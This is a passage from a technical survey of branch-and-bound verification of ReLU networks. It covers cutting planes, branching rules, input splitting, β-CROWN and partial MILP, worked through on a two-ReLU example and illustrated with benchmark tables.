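Each cut adds a constraint to every later subproblem. If a verifier solves thousands of relaxations, a cut that raises the bound slightly but makes each relaxation slower to solve may leave the verifier with a worse bound at the deadline. LP solvers were already too slow for large networks before cuts were added, so much of the research has looked for ways to use cuts without an LP solver.

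One approach uses multipliers, as in the dual methods for the triangle relaxation. The Anderson family has exponentially many inequalities, each with its own multiplier, but nearly all the multipliers can be zero. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets* (De Palma et al., 2021) keeps a short list of inequalities whose multipliers may be positive, and extends it by adding the most violated inequality. The method runs on a GPU.

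*Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay et al., 2021) shrinks the family of cuts by dividing a neuron's inputs into a few groups and treating each group's weighted sum as one input. A single group gives the standard encoding, while one group per input gives a relaxation as tight as the full family's. For a neuron with 784 inputs, using ten groups reduces the number of possible sets from 2⁷⁸⁴ to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, but makes the relaxation somewhat looser.

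*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which extends bound propagation to arbitrary cuts. A cut can be any linear inequality in the ReLU inputs, the ReLU outputs and the relaxed binary variables, from any combination of layers. Each cut gets a multiplier β ≥ 0, as in weak duality.

The running example shows how this works. For any β ≥ 0, the cut y₂ + x₂ ≤ 1 implies

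f ≥ 2.25 − y₁ − 0.5y₂ + β(y₂ + x₂ − 1),

because the last term is never positive. For β up to 0.5, y₂ still has a negative coefficient (or zero), so bound propagation replaces both outputs with the upper sides of their triangles and obtains

f ≥ 0.75 − (0.75 − 0.5β)x₁ − (0.25 − 0.5β)x₂.

The minimum over the box is β − 0.25, which equals the old bound of −0.25 at β = 0. The property is proven once β exceeds 0.25, and β = 0.5 gives the exact minimum. GCP-CROWN finds good values of β by gradient steps, just as α-CROWN finds good slopes.

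### Borrowing cuts from a MILP solver

GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from CPLEX, since Gurobi cannot export the ones it finds. CPLEX runs on the CPU with branching turned off, so it spends all its time generating cuts for the root problem, while a GPU runs the branch and bound. The verifier applies new cuts to all later subproblems as they arrive. The cuts are valid there because every subproblem's solutions are also solutions of the root problem. If no cuts arrive, the method is the same as β-CROWN, an earlier verifier whose bound propagation gives each split constraint its own multiplier.

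Zhang and colleagues also changed the search order. When there are more subproblems than the GPU can process at once, the verifier starts with those that have the highest lower bounds, the reverse of best-bound search. These easy subproblems need few cuts, and CPLEX has time to find stronger cuts before the verifier reaches the hard ones. This order suits a search that will probably finish, but a run that stops early may return an overall bound that has barely improved.

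GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every instance of oval20, a benchmark of CIFAR-10 network properties with a one-hour time limit. The table shows averages over the 100 properties of the smallest network. The first two rows come from earlier publications, so their times may reflect different hardware.

| Method | Time (s) | Subproblems | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation with LP checks (Xu and colleagues) | 695 | 119,523 | 17% |
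| Active sets (De Palma and colleagues) | 382 | 12,005 | 7% |
| β-CROWN, no cuts | 118 | 208,018 | 3% |
| Gurobi with neuron bounds from α-CROWN | 336 | 8,523 | 3% |
| GCP-CROWN | 4 | 2,581 | 0% |

Three properties that timed out at 3,600 seconds account for 108 seconds of β-CROWN's 118-second average, so most of the improvement in the average comes from those three. On the network with the most layers, β-CROWN had no timeouts and needed fewer subproblems than GCP-CROWN (41 versus 111), but GCP-CROWN was slightly faster.

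The harder oval21 benchmark has 30 instances, three of which an attack had already refuted. GCP-CROWN verified 23 (22 according to the paper's text). The best tools in the 2021 competition verified 11, MN-BaB verified 10, and Gurobi with α-CROWN's neuron bounds verified 15.

Zhang and colleagues then examined the cuts for 39 properties in this benchmark that bound propagation alone could not prove. GCP-CROWN used an average of 1,683 cuts per property. Before any split, the average lower bound was −2.54, and the cuts raised it by 0.51, with improvements ranging from 0.04 to 1.54. GCP-CROWN proved only four of the properties without branching. On average, the cuts closed about a fifth of the distance to zero, leaving the rest to branching. They still greatly reduced the work, because a better bound in every subproblem lets the verifier discard subproblems after fewer splits.

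Of the 65,647 cuts, 99.5% involved more than one layer, and all included at least one binary variable. Multi-neuron relaxations of a single layer cannot express most of these cuts. However, a rounding error in CPLEX could make an imported cut exclude a true solution.

### Cuts from settled subproblems

CPLEX may find no cuts at all for a large network before the time runs out. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, therefore take their cuts from the branch and bound itself. Their method, BICCOS, uses the subproblems that the search has already proven safe. If every input with ReLUs A and B both inactive has a positive margin, no counterexample can have both inactive, so the verifier can require a_A + a_B ≥ 1. In general, if P is the set of ReLUs that the splits made active and N the set they made inactive,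 the cut is

Σ aᵢ (over P) − Σ aᵢ (over N) ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of ReLUs in P. Only the settled combination violates it.

Unlike the earlier cuts, these remove real inputs, but only inputs already known to have a positive margin, so they are safe for deciding whether a counterexample exists. But the minimum of the new relaxation is not by itself a lower bound on the margin over the whole box. To report such a bound, a verifier must take the smallest of that minimum and the bounds of the subproblems used to derive the cuts.

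An inferred cut is useless in the tree that produced it unless it is strengthened, because every other subproblem in that tree differs from the settled one in at least one split and so already satisfies the cut. BICCOS strengthens the cut by removing splits that the proof did not need. In the two-ReLU network, the subproblem with the first ReLU inactive and the second active has a margin of at least 1.25, which gives the cut a₂ ≤ a₁. But the margin is also at least 1.25 when the first ReLU is inactive and the second is unrestricted, so the shorter cut a₁ = 1 holds. This cut also restricts subproblems in which the second ReLU is inactive.

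To choose which splits to remove, BICCOS measures how much each one raised the lower bound. It keeps the splits with positive multipliers and drops some of the others, starting with the least influential. It then recomputes the bound. If the bound is still positive, the shorter cut is valid and BICCOS tries to shorten it again.

Subproblems near the root have fewer splits and give shorter cuts, so BICCOS searches the tree level by level. Before the main search, it can also grow several small trees that begin with different splits. A cut from one tree can help in all the others, even without strengthening. After a short time, BICCOS keeps the tree it has expanded most often and discards the others but keeps their cuts. All subproblems share one list of cuts, so BICCOS doesn't have to rewrite the list whenever a split fixes a binary variable.

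The table shows how many instances each method verified. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks consist of image classifiers with 14 to 32 million parameters.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN, no cuts | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 (small networks) | 20 | 25 | 26 |
| CIFAR-100 (2024) | 119 | 119 | 125 |
| Tiny ImageNet (2024) | 135 | 134 | 140 |

CPLEX's cuts helped on the small networks but not on the large ones, where GCP-CROWN verified one fewer instance than the same verifier without cuts. BICCOS gained five or six instances on each large benchmark, a modest improvement given that up to 168 CIFAR-100 instances and 157 Tiny ImageNet instances could be true.

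On the small networks, BICCOS's result relies on both its own inferred cuts and cuts from CPLEX. With its inferred cuts alone, it verified 22 of the oval22 instances, three fewer than GCP-CROWN. Whether the default version also runs CPLEX depends on the size of the problem.

Inferred cuts did better on adversarially trained networks. On one MNIST network, β-CROWN verified 71% of 200 images and GCP-CROWN 70.5%. BICCOS verified 76.5% with inferred cuts alone, the highest share possible because an attack had succeeded on all the other images. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, the share verified rose from 47.5% without cuts to 49% with GCP-CROWN and 54.5% with BICCOS. The average time per image also rose, from 6.4 seconds to 10.1 and 17.8. Zhou and colleagues attribute such increases in time partly to the additional, harder instances the method solves.

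### Shortening cuts with implications

*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) shortens inferred cuts by first finding how the ReLUs constrain one another. The method fixes each unstable ReLU as active and then as inactive, running a fast bounding step each time. If no counterexample remains, the ReLU must be in the opposite state. If another ReLU becomes stable, the method records an implication, such as "if A is active, B is active".

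In the two-ReLU network, fixing the first ReLU as inactive gives a bound of 1.25, so the first ReLU must be active in any counterexample. Fixing the second ReLU gives a bound of 0.25 whether it is active or inactive, so no counterexample exists and the property is proven before the search begins.

On larger networks, the implications are more likely to shorten cuts than to finish the proof. Suppose the search has ruled out the combination of A active, B active and C inactive. If A being active implies that B is active, the verifier can drop B from the cut, which then applies to every subproblem with A active and C inactive. A standard solver for logical formulas finds these simplifications much faster than the verifier can compute new bounds.

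The bounding steps take longer because each round needs two for every unstable ReLU, so Davis and Wu repeat them only when the search has permanently fixed more ReLUs and no temporary splits are in force. They added the method to α,β-CROWN, which uses BICCOS cuts, and to Marabou, a verifier that gets similar cuts from proofs that subproblems contain no counterexample. Davis and Wu report up to 34% more proven instances. This figure is for the whole method, which also uses implications to discard subproblems directly, and not for shorter cuts alone.

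## Choosing which ReLU to split

The search of the two-ReLU network, f(x) = 2.25 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on [−1, 1]², took five relaxations because it began with the first ReLU. If the solver splits the second ReLU first, three are enough. In the inactive child, y₂ = 0 and only the first ReLU still has a triangle, so

f ≥ 2.25 − (0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1) = 1.25 − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂.

In the active child, y₂ = x₁ − x₂ and f ≥ 1.25 − x₁. The lower bounds on f in the two children both have a minimum of 0.25 over the box, so one split proves the property and raises the overall lower bound to the true minimum.

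A branching rule chooses which ReLU to split. It has to predict how much each split would raise the lower bounds of the two resulting subproblems, and the prediction must not take more time than a better choice would save.

### Strong branching

The most direct method is to try every split. Strong branching computes the bounds of both children for each unstable ReLU and then keeps the best split. In the example, it would find these values, starting from a root bound of −0.25:

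| ReLU split | Bound if inactive | Bound if active | Smaller gain | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The rule has to combine each ReLU's two gains into one score. Bunel and colleagues mention the minimum, the maximum and the product. Here the minimum and the product favour the second ReLU, while the maximum favours the first. The smaller gain is a natural score because the overall lower bound is the minimum over the subproblems, but using it does not always produce the smallest tree. In Le Bodic and Nemhauser's model, gains of 2 and 49 gave a far smaller tree than gains of 10 and 10.

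Strong branching takes too long for most networks. With 300 unstable ReLUs, it must bound 600 children to make one choice. On an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, Bunel and colleagues needed more than two seconds per linear program. At that speed, bounding 600 children would take about 20 minutes.

### The BaBSR score

BaBSR, the ReLU-splitting verifier of Bunel and colleagues, replaces these trials with an estimate. For each unstable ReLU, let h = −ul/(u − l) be the height of its triangle at z = 0, s = u/(u − l) the slope of the triangle's upper side, and c the constant in the ReLU's input. A backward pass through the network also gives a weight w, the amount by which the bound falls per unit of the ReLU's output. The estimated gains are:

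- if inactive: h·max(w, 0) + s·w·c
- if active: h·max(w, 0) − (1 − s)·w·c

The score is the absolute value of the smaller estimate, and BaBSR splits the ReLU with the highest score. It can score every ReLU in the network with one backward pass.

In the example, both constants are zero and both triangles have height 1, so the scores equal the weights, 1 and 0.5. BaBSR would split the first ReLU, which is the worse choice, because the score leaves out how a split changes the coefficients of earlier layers, or here of the inputs. The root bound is the minimum of 0.75 − 0.75x₁ − 0.25x₂. Making the first ReLU active changes this expression to 1.75 − 1.25x₁ − 0.75x₂. The constant rises by 1, which matches the score, but the larger coefficients cancel the whole gain at (1, 1).

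With thirty copies of the network, BaBSR would make the same mistake of splitting first ReLUs before second ones. The finished tree would have about 37 billion leaves instead of 1.07 billion, assuming that BaBSR breaks ties in favour of copies whose first ReLU is active.

Including the changes in earlier layers would take up to two backward passes for every candidate. Bunel and colleagues argue that the terms they keep usually dominate when the weights in each layer have similar sizes. They found the scores unreliable when all the scores are close to zero. In that case, they recommend choosing a ReLU at random, with a preference for layers that are not sparse. The score also did badly on artificial networks with highly correlated neurons, where splitting one ReLU strongly affects the others in its layer. Gurobi's general MILP solver did best on those networks.

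On trained MNIST networks, BaBSR did much better than earlier ReLU-splitting verifiers. Bunel and colleagues first tried properties that a Gurobi MILP could settle within 100 seconds. Reluplex, Planet and Neurify, which split ReLUs by other rules or in no particular order, settled none of them in that time. BaBSR was faster than the MILP on most of these properties and stayed ahead on harder ones for the network with 4,804 ReLUs. On a smaller version with 1,226 ReLUs, the MILP was slightly ahead on the hardest properties. Bunel and colleagues suspect that the score BaBSR uses to choose a ReLU becomes less accurate after many splits. This was less likely to happen on the larger network, where slow linear programs limited BaBSR to at most a tenth as many splits.

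### Filtered smart branching

Filtered smart branching (FSB), introduced by De Palma and colleagues, uses scores only to draw up a short list. From each layer, it takes the ReLU with the highest score and the one with the highest value of h·max(w, 0). It then uses bound propagation to compute a bound for both children of each candidate, and splits the candidate with the largest value of

min(bound if inactive, bound if active).

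This is strong branching with fewer candidates and faster bounds.

De Palma and colleagues also changed the BaBSR score, aiming to favour splits that help both children. However, their formula as printed gives the larger of the two estimated gains instead of the smaller, which seems to work against that aim. The trial bounds in the second step do favour balanced splits.

A short list can leave out the best candidate. The two-ReLU network has a single hidden layer, and both measures rank the first ReLU highest, so FSB as published would test only that ReLU and wrongly split it, as BaBSR does. If both ReLUs were on the list, the trial bounds would be −0.25 for the first and 0.25 for the second, and FSB would correctly choose the second.

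### Learned rules and the measured effect

A third approach is to train a model to predict good splits. Lu and Kumar trained a graph neural network to imitate strong branching, with the structure of the network being verified as its input. Their method falls back on the BaBSR score when the predicted split turns out poorly.

De Palma and colleagues compared these rules on CIFAR-10 networks, using the same bounding method and a one-hour limit. Each column averages over 100 properties, and a timeout counts as an hour.

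| Rule | Time, smallest network (s) | Subproblems | Timed out | Time, deepest network (s) | Subproblems | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR score | 823 | 146,700 | 20% | 234 | 15,443 | 4% |
| Modified score alone | 704 | 125,989 | 17% | 256 | 13,573 | 4% |
| Graph neural network | 634 | 92,904 | 14% | 88 | 3,959 | 1% |
| FSB | 546 | 85,434 | 12% | 32 | 1,702 | 0% |

FSB reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of 1.7 on the smallest network and 9 on the deepest. It also outperformed the learned rule, though it needs no training. On the deepest network, using the modified score alone took longer than using the original, despite needing fewer subproblems, because it tended to choose ReLUs in early layers. Splitting an early ReLU affects the neuron bounds of more layers, and this version of the verifier recomputed all of them.

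The benchmark may exaggerate the advantage over BaBSR. Lu and Kumar chose the size of each input box to make the property reasonably difficult for BaBSR, so the benchmark excludes properties that BaBSR would have solved easily.

Researchers are still trying to learn better splitting rules. *Learning to Split* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to guide the choice. It gives a small example, similar to the two-ReLU case, in which one split rules out a whole branch immediately while another leaves both children open.

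### Looking more than one split ahead

A split can also be valuable because of the splits it makes possible later. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (July 2026) extended the trials to two levels in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*. After each trial split, a fast rule picks another ReLU in each child, and the verifier splits again before it scores the result. They describe FSB as the one-level case and as the current state-of-the-art rule in α,β-CROWN.

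To combine the scores a and b of two branches, they use

ab/(a + b + 1),

which rewards balance. Scores of 9 and 1 give about 0.8, while 5 and 5 give about 2.3. Applied to the gains in the two-ReLU network, the formula gives 0 for the first ReLU and 0.125 for the second, so it makes the right choice. The scores can measure improvements in bounds, as in the α,β-CROWN version, or count how many ReLUs become stable, as in the version for Marabou, which runs on CPUs.

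Two-level trials take longer, so the verifiers use them only near the top of the tree, where a poor choice affects the most subproblems. In Marabou, lookahead increased the time for one easy property from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds but reduced the time for a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds.

Lookahead's largest improvement in Marabou was on the NAP benchmark, where it solved 47 of 235 instances, compared with 30 using the BaBSR score. This is the 57% gain that the abstract reports. The gain depended on the depth setting, because the two neighbouring values each gave only 36 solved instances. On networks with two, four and six layers of 256 ReLUs, lookahead changed the number of solved instances by between −3 and +6 out of 500.

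In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved two more instances than FSB across six benchmarks. It reduced the average time for solved instances by 8% to 22% on the true properties that required branch and bound. One would expect a smaller improvement over FSB because FSB already tests its candidates.

Trial splits also produce neuron bounds that hold without the split. If a neuron's input is at least 0.1 in one child and at least 0.3 in the other, it is at least 0.1 in the parent, so its ReLU is stable there. Davis and colleagues used this in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, because CROWN's choice of slopes can make some bounds looser when others become tighter. The looser bounds would still be valid, so keeping the old bound whenever it is tighter should be enough, although Davis and colleagues call the step unsound in α,β-CROWN.

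### Splitting the input box instead

A verifier can also split the input box instead of a ReLU. Each half is still a box, so no subproblem is empty. Recomputing the neuron bounds for each half can tighten them in every layer, whereas a ReLU split usually tightens them only in later layers.

In the two-ReLU network, halving the range of x₁ raises the overall bound from −0.25 to −0.083. The half with x₁ ≥ 0 has the lower of the two bounds, and halving that range again raises the bound to 0.05, which proves the property. Input splitting takes five relaxations here, compared with three for the better ReLU split. It also never reaches the exact minimum of 0.25, because the second ReLU's input is zero at the corner (1, 1). This ReLU therefore stays unstable in every box around that corner, and its triangle keeps the bound slightly below the minimum.

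Input splitting works best when the network has few inputs. Bunel and colleagues tested it on ACAS, a set of 188 properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Their best method chose which input to split by computing fast bounds on the two subproblems each split would create, only ten bounds in total. It solved 98.4% of the properties within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.3% in two hours. Most of this advantage came from choosing the input well and recomputing the neuron bounds. A simpler version that always halved the longest side of the box did only slightly better than a method that split ReLUs in a fixed order.

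With 784 pixels, the same test would need 1,568 child bounds, and even the best choice would achieve little. If all the weights are equal, halving one pixel's range narrows the range of the pixels' weighted sum by about 0.06%. On the MNIST networks, the method that had done best on ACAS did much worse than the MILP. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) likewise chooses ReLU splitting because it is more effective with many inputs. Input splitting can also do badly with few inputs. On the artificial networks with correlated neurons, which had at most 25 inputs, the input-splitting methods did worst.

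### Bounding many subproblems on a GPU

A general MILP solver solves a linear program at each node of the tree. On a large network, each linear program can take seconds, even when the solver starts from the parent's multipliers. Specialised verifiers use faster bounds and compute many of them together. De Palma and colleagues take the 100 to 1,600 open subproblems with the lowest bounds, choose a split for each, and bound all their children at once on a GPU. This is close to best-bound search, so the overall lower bound keeps rising while the search runs.

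Speed alone is not enough if the bounds are too loose. De Palma and colleagues kept the BaBSR rule and changed only the method that bounds each subproblem. On the smallest network, they found:

| Bounding method | Time (s) | Subproblems | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation with fixed slopes | 2,418 | 725,628 | 66% |
| Lagrangian decomposition | 809 | 166,478 | 20% |
| Linear programs in Gurobi | 1,352 | 7,014 | 25% |

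Bound propagation with fixed slopes processed a hundred times as many subproblems as Gurobi but proved far fewer properties. It makes a single pass, so it cannot use the parent subproblem's multipliers, whereas Lagrangian decomposition starts from them and improves them.

Xu and colleagues reached a similar result when they tested the two parts of their method, batches and optimised slopes, separately. On the easiest CIFAR-10 properties, BaBSR with linear programs took 522 seconds on average, and the full method took 12. The average was 587 seconds with batches alone and 94 with optimised slopes alone.

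### Contradictory splits and β-CROWN

When a ReLU split fixes y = 0 or y = z, simple bound propagation uses the new equation but ignores the condition on z that comes with it. Xu and colleagues prove that this can prevent the search from ever deciding a property, even after it has split every ReLU. In their example, two separate ReLUs have the same input x in [−1, 1], and the output is

f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

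The output is always 0, so the property f ≥ 0 holds. But one of the four subproblems makes the first ReLU inactive and the second active, which turns f into −x. This requires both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, so only x = 0 is feasible, but bound propagation still minimises −x over the whole interval and returns −1. No ReLUs remain to split, so the bound cannot improve.

The verifier is still sound, since ignoring a condition can only lower the bound. But it is not complete, and a single infeasible subproblem can hold down the overall lower bound. Xu and colleagues prove that completeness returns if a linear program (LP) checks the subproblems in which every ReLU is split and removes the infeasible ones. Those subproblems contain no triangle relaxations, so the LP describes them exactly. In practice, their verifier calls the LP solver earlier, once it has 12,000 open subproblems. If the LP settles one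 of them, the verifier tries its parent next, because settling the parent removes the whole subtree.

β-CROWN, introduced by Wang and colleagues in 2021, puts the missing conditions into the bound itself. Each split gets a multiplier β ≥ 0. If the ReLU is active, then z ≥ 0 throughout the subproblem and

f ≥ f − βz.

If the ReLU is inactive, then z ≤ 0 and f ≥ f + βz. In the contradictory subproblem above, a multiplier of 1 for the inactive ReLU and 0 for the active one gives f ≥ −x + x = 0, the exact answer. The verifier adds these terms before the backward pass and improves β by gradient steps, which it can stop at any time, as with the slopes α. If a subproblem contains no points, suitable multipliers can raise the bound as high as required, which proves that the subproblem is empty. Gradient steps may not find the best multipliers in the time available, so a final LP check can still be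 useful.

### Specialised verifiers and a general solver

De Palma and colleagues combined FSB, GPU batches and Lagrangian decomposition in a verifier called BaDNB, and compared it with Gurobi solving the full MILP on six CPU cores. On the smallest CIFAR-10 network, BaDNB timed out on 7% of the properties and Gurobi on 57%. On a network with 16,643 ReLUs, BaDNB timed out on 4.9% and Gurobi on 25.6%. Gurobi explored an average of 103 subproblems there, compared with 2,064 for BaDNB.

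Weak neuron bounds probably explain part of Gurobi's result. De Palma and colleagues computed them with interval arithmetic and a simple form of bound propagation to save time before the search. In the GCP-CROWN tests a year later, Gurobi used neuron bounds from α-CROWN and timed out on only 3% of the properties of the smallest network. The hardware and possibly the Gurobi version also differed, so the neuron bounds may not explain the whole difference.

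## Spending a fixed time budget

A verifier with a time limit can run one exact search until time runs out, solve many smaller programs to completion, or give up on a hopeless instance and move on to the next. These approaches are best compared by how much each proves in the same time.

### What a longer limit achieves

The simplest option is to let the same search run for longer. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, tested this with α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with ReLU splits. Their smallest network classifies MNIST digits, has five hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, and was trained without any technique to make verification easier. At ε = 0.026, α,β-CROWN verified 33 of 100 images with a limit of 10 seconds, 35 with 30 seconds, and 40 with 2,000 seconds. Another ten images had a wrong prediction or a known counterexample, so 50 remained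 undecided at the longest limit.

Between the shortest and longest time limits, the mean time per image rose from 7 seconds to 1,026. Over 100 images, this added 28 hours and produced seven more proofs, or one for every four extra hours. Nearly all of the extra time went into the 50 images that the verifier never settled.

Other complete methods also performed poorly, even with 10,000 seconds per image. A full MILP, with a binary variable for every unstable ReLU, verified 40 images. Marabou verified 28, and nnenum, a verifier that computes the set of outputs a network can reach, verified 49.

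### Keeping only a few binary variables

Liao and colleagues propose a different use of the time, which they call partial MILP. It keeps binary variables for a few chosen ReLUs and replaces the others with their triangle relaxations. The resulting problem is a relaxation of the original, so its minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum. With K binary variables, the search tree has at most 2^K leaves, so the solver can usually finish if K is small.

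The incumbent value of a partial MILP may not be an upper bound on the margin, because the relaxed ReLUs can have outputs that the network cannot produce. For example, if only the first ReLU of the two-ReLU network is binary, the program's minimum is −0.25 at (1, 1), where the real margin is 0.25. If the incumbent is negative, the program's minimum must be negative too, so the current set of binary ReLUs is too small for a proof.

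The method computes neuron bounds one layer at a time:

1. Compute the bounds for the first hidden layer by interval arithmetic, which is exact there.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, choose the K unstable ReLUs in earlier layers that affect it most.
3. Minimise and maximise the neuron's input with only those ReLUs binary, using the neuron bounds already found for earlier layers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each later layer, ending with the output.

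Neurons in the same layer do not depend on one another, so their programs can run in parallel. In the worst case, a network with N neurons requires solving about N programs with 2^K linear programs each, instead of a few programs with up to 2^N each. On the network with 500 ReLUs, Liao and colleagues keep at least 48 ReLUs binary for each neuron in the second layer, 21 in the third, 11 in the fourth, 6 in the fifth and 14 for each output. On one image, the programs took 0.41 seconds each on average.

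Tighter bounds in one layer also shrink the triangles in the next. When Liao and colleagues computed the second layer's bounds with linear programs instead of partial MILPs, they could only obtain much looser bounds for the third layer. They therefore solve many small programs, one for each neuron, instead of a single larger one for each output.

### Choosing the ReLUs

The method depends on choosing the right ReLUs. An earlier version by Huang and colleagues (2020) considered only the layer just before the target neuron and ranked each ReLU by the width of its bounds times the size of its outgoing weight.

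Liao and colleagues first solve the LP relaxation and then look at where its solution differs from the real network. For a ReLU in the last hidden layer, their solution-aware score is the error in its relaxed output multiplied by the size of its outgoing weight. In the two-ReLU network, the relaxed solution is (1, 1) with y₁ = 2 and y₂ = 1, while the true outputs are 2 and 0:

| ReLU | Weight | Relaxed output | True output | Score |
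|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The score correctly selects the second ReLU, whereas BaBSR chooses the first. With a binary variable for only the second ReLU, the partial MILP has a minimum of 0.25, which is the exact answer.

For a ReLU two layers before the target, computing the score requires propagating the correction through the next layer. If the next ReLU's relaxed output lies on the upper side of its triangle, the correction is multiplied by the slope of that side. If the output lies on a lower side, the correction passes through unchanged when the ReLU is active and becomes zero when it is inactive, unless the correction is large enough to change the ReLU's state. The BaBSR and FSB scores always use the upper side's slope because they are computed without a relaxed solution.

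Liao and colleagues prove that a ReLU's solution-aware score is at least as large as the improvement from making only that ReLU binary. A ReLU with a score of zero therefore cannot help on its own, but it may help in combination with others, because the relaxed solution changes once other ReLUs become binary.

On one layer of a CIFAR-10 network, for one image, four ReLUs chosen by this score gave the same accuracy as 24 chosen by Huang and colleagues' rule, and ten gave the same accuracy as 22 chosen by the FSB score.

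A few binary variables can provide most of the benefit. The next table shows the average width of the neuron bounds in the third layer of the 500-ReLU network, again for one image.

| Binary ReLUs | Time (s) | Mean width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 1.37 |
| 20 | 42.1 | 1.15 |
| 29 | 373 | 1.00 |
| 116 (maximum) | 3,300 | 0.90 |

With 20 binary ReLUs, the solver achieves 71% of the reduction it achieves with 116, in about 1% of the time. Beyond 25, the time rises steeply while the bounds improve only slightly.

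### A finished relaxation and an interrupted exact program

Liao and colleagues also compared partial MILP with a full MILP stopped early. They used CNN-B-Adv, a CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 ReLUs, and gave both methods the same neuron bounds for the hidden layers. Partial MILP produced a better bound than full MILP at every time limit they tried, up to 2,000 seconds, and was more than ten times faster while also being more accurate.

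This test covered one image and only the output neuron furthest from verification. A better bound was not necessarily enough for a proof. In a related test on the same image, the best bound with 60 binary ReLUs was still 0.315 short of the value needed.

A second comparison measured the width of neuron bounds in a smaller network. With six binary ReLUs, partial MILP reached a width of 2.80 in 21 seconds, while the full program needed 407 seconds. With eight, it reached 2.69 in 27 seconds, tighter than the full program's 2.74 after 606 seconds. Liao and colleagues say these bounds come from layer 7 of their smallest network, but that network has only five hidden layers, so it is unclear which one they tested.

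A less accurate program can give a better bound in a fixed time. The exact program has the higher minimum, but a stopped run returns the lowest bound among its open subproblems, which may be far below that minimum. In the two-ReLU network, a full search that splits the first ReLU first still has a bound of −0.25 after three relaxations. The partial program, in which only the second ReLU is binary, finishes after three relaxations and proves a bound of 0.25.

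The solver could have done just as well on the full program by splitting the second ReLU first. In general, a solver working on the full program would reach the partial program's bound with the same tree if it split only the chosen ReLUs, in best-bound order. Partial MILP helps because it keeps the solver from spending time on ReLUs that hardly affect the bound.

Keeping only some ReLUs binary helps much less when many ReLUs matter equally. In the thirty-copy network, keeping 20 of the second ReLUs binary gives a bound of −4.75 after about two million relaxations. Best-bound search on the full program reaches the same bound with the same work if it splits the second ReLUs. The full search can then continue to a proof, but the partial program has no binary ReLUs left to split.

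### Combining fast and slow methods

Most verification tasks include some easy instances, and solving hundreds of small programs for these would waste time. Liao and colleagues therefore run α,β-CROWN first, for 10 seconds on smaller networks and 30 on larger ones, and use partial MILP only on the images it leaves undecided. They call the combination Hybrid MILP. The table shows the share of 100 images left undecided, with the mean time per image in brackets.

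| Network | ReLUs | α,β-CROWN, 10 s limit | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5 × 100 | 500 | 57% (7 s) | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| MNIST 5 × 200 | 1,000 | 50% (7 s) | 46% (930 s) | 9% (80 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| MNIST 8 × 100 | 800 | 63% (7 s) | 58% (1,163 s) | 21% (102 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| MNIST 8 × 200 | 1,600 | 56% (7 s) | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
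| MNIST 6 × 500 | 3,000 | 53% (6 s) | 50% (1,002 s) | | 10% (402 s) |
| CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 28% (4 s) | 20% (373 s) | | 11% (417 s) |
| ResNet | 107,496 | 0% (2 s) | 0% (2 s) | | 0% (2 s) |

On the first five networks, Hybrid MILP left far fewer images undecided than α,β-CROWN with its longest time limit, and took less time. On CNN-B-Adv, Hybrid MILP took slightly longer but left about half as many undecided. The ResNet is easy to verify because of how it was trained, but it classifies only 29% of the images correctly.

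Refined β-CROWN computes some neuron bounds with full MILPs, then runs an ordinary branch and bound. On the smallest network, it left the same 13% undecided as Hybrid MILP, so most of the improvement there seems to come from tighter neuron bounds, which either method can supply. Partial MILP is faster and still works on networks too large for the refined method. In Liao and colleagues' table, Refined β-CROWN takes at most twice as long on the networks it can handle, although they conclude that other methods are more than ten times slower on hard instances.

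The comparison has other limits. With 100 images per network, a difference of one or two points means little. Liao and colleagues chose six of the seven networks because they are hard for branch and bound. They set the number of binary ReLUs by experiment, but reused existing α,β-CROWN settings apart from the time limit. They had no access to CPLEX, so the comparison omits GCP-CROWN's cuts. It also omits BICCOS. Partial MILP used 20 CPU threads, while α,β-CROWN used a GPU.

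### Predicting a time-out

If half the images will time out, a verifier could save most of its time by stopping early on them. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, trained classifiers to recognise these images. Every 10 seconds, a classifier estimates the chance that the run will not finish within its 600-second limit, and the verifier stops if the estimate is above 99%.

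Some of the classifier's inputs stay fixed during a run, such as the margin at the original image, the smallest margin an attack has found, the first lower bound and the number of unstable ReLUs. Others change as the search proceeds, such as the current bounds, the depth of the tree, the number of subproblems and the share already proven. A random forest makes each prediction by combining the votes of 200 decision trees.

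Kaulen and colleagues tested three verifiers on up to eleven benchmarks. On average, early stopping reduced the running time by 64%. These are some of the results for α,β-CROWN:

| Benchmark | GPU hours, full limit | GPU hours, stopping early | Solved, full limit | Solved, stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5 × 100 | 31.4 | 22.0 | 868 | 868 |
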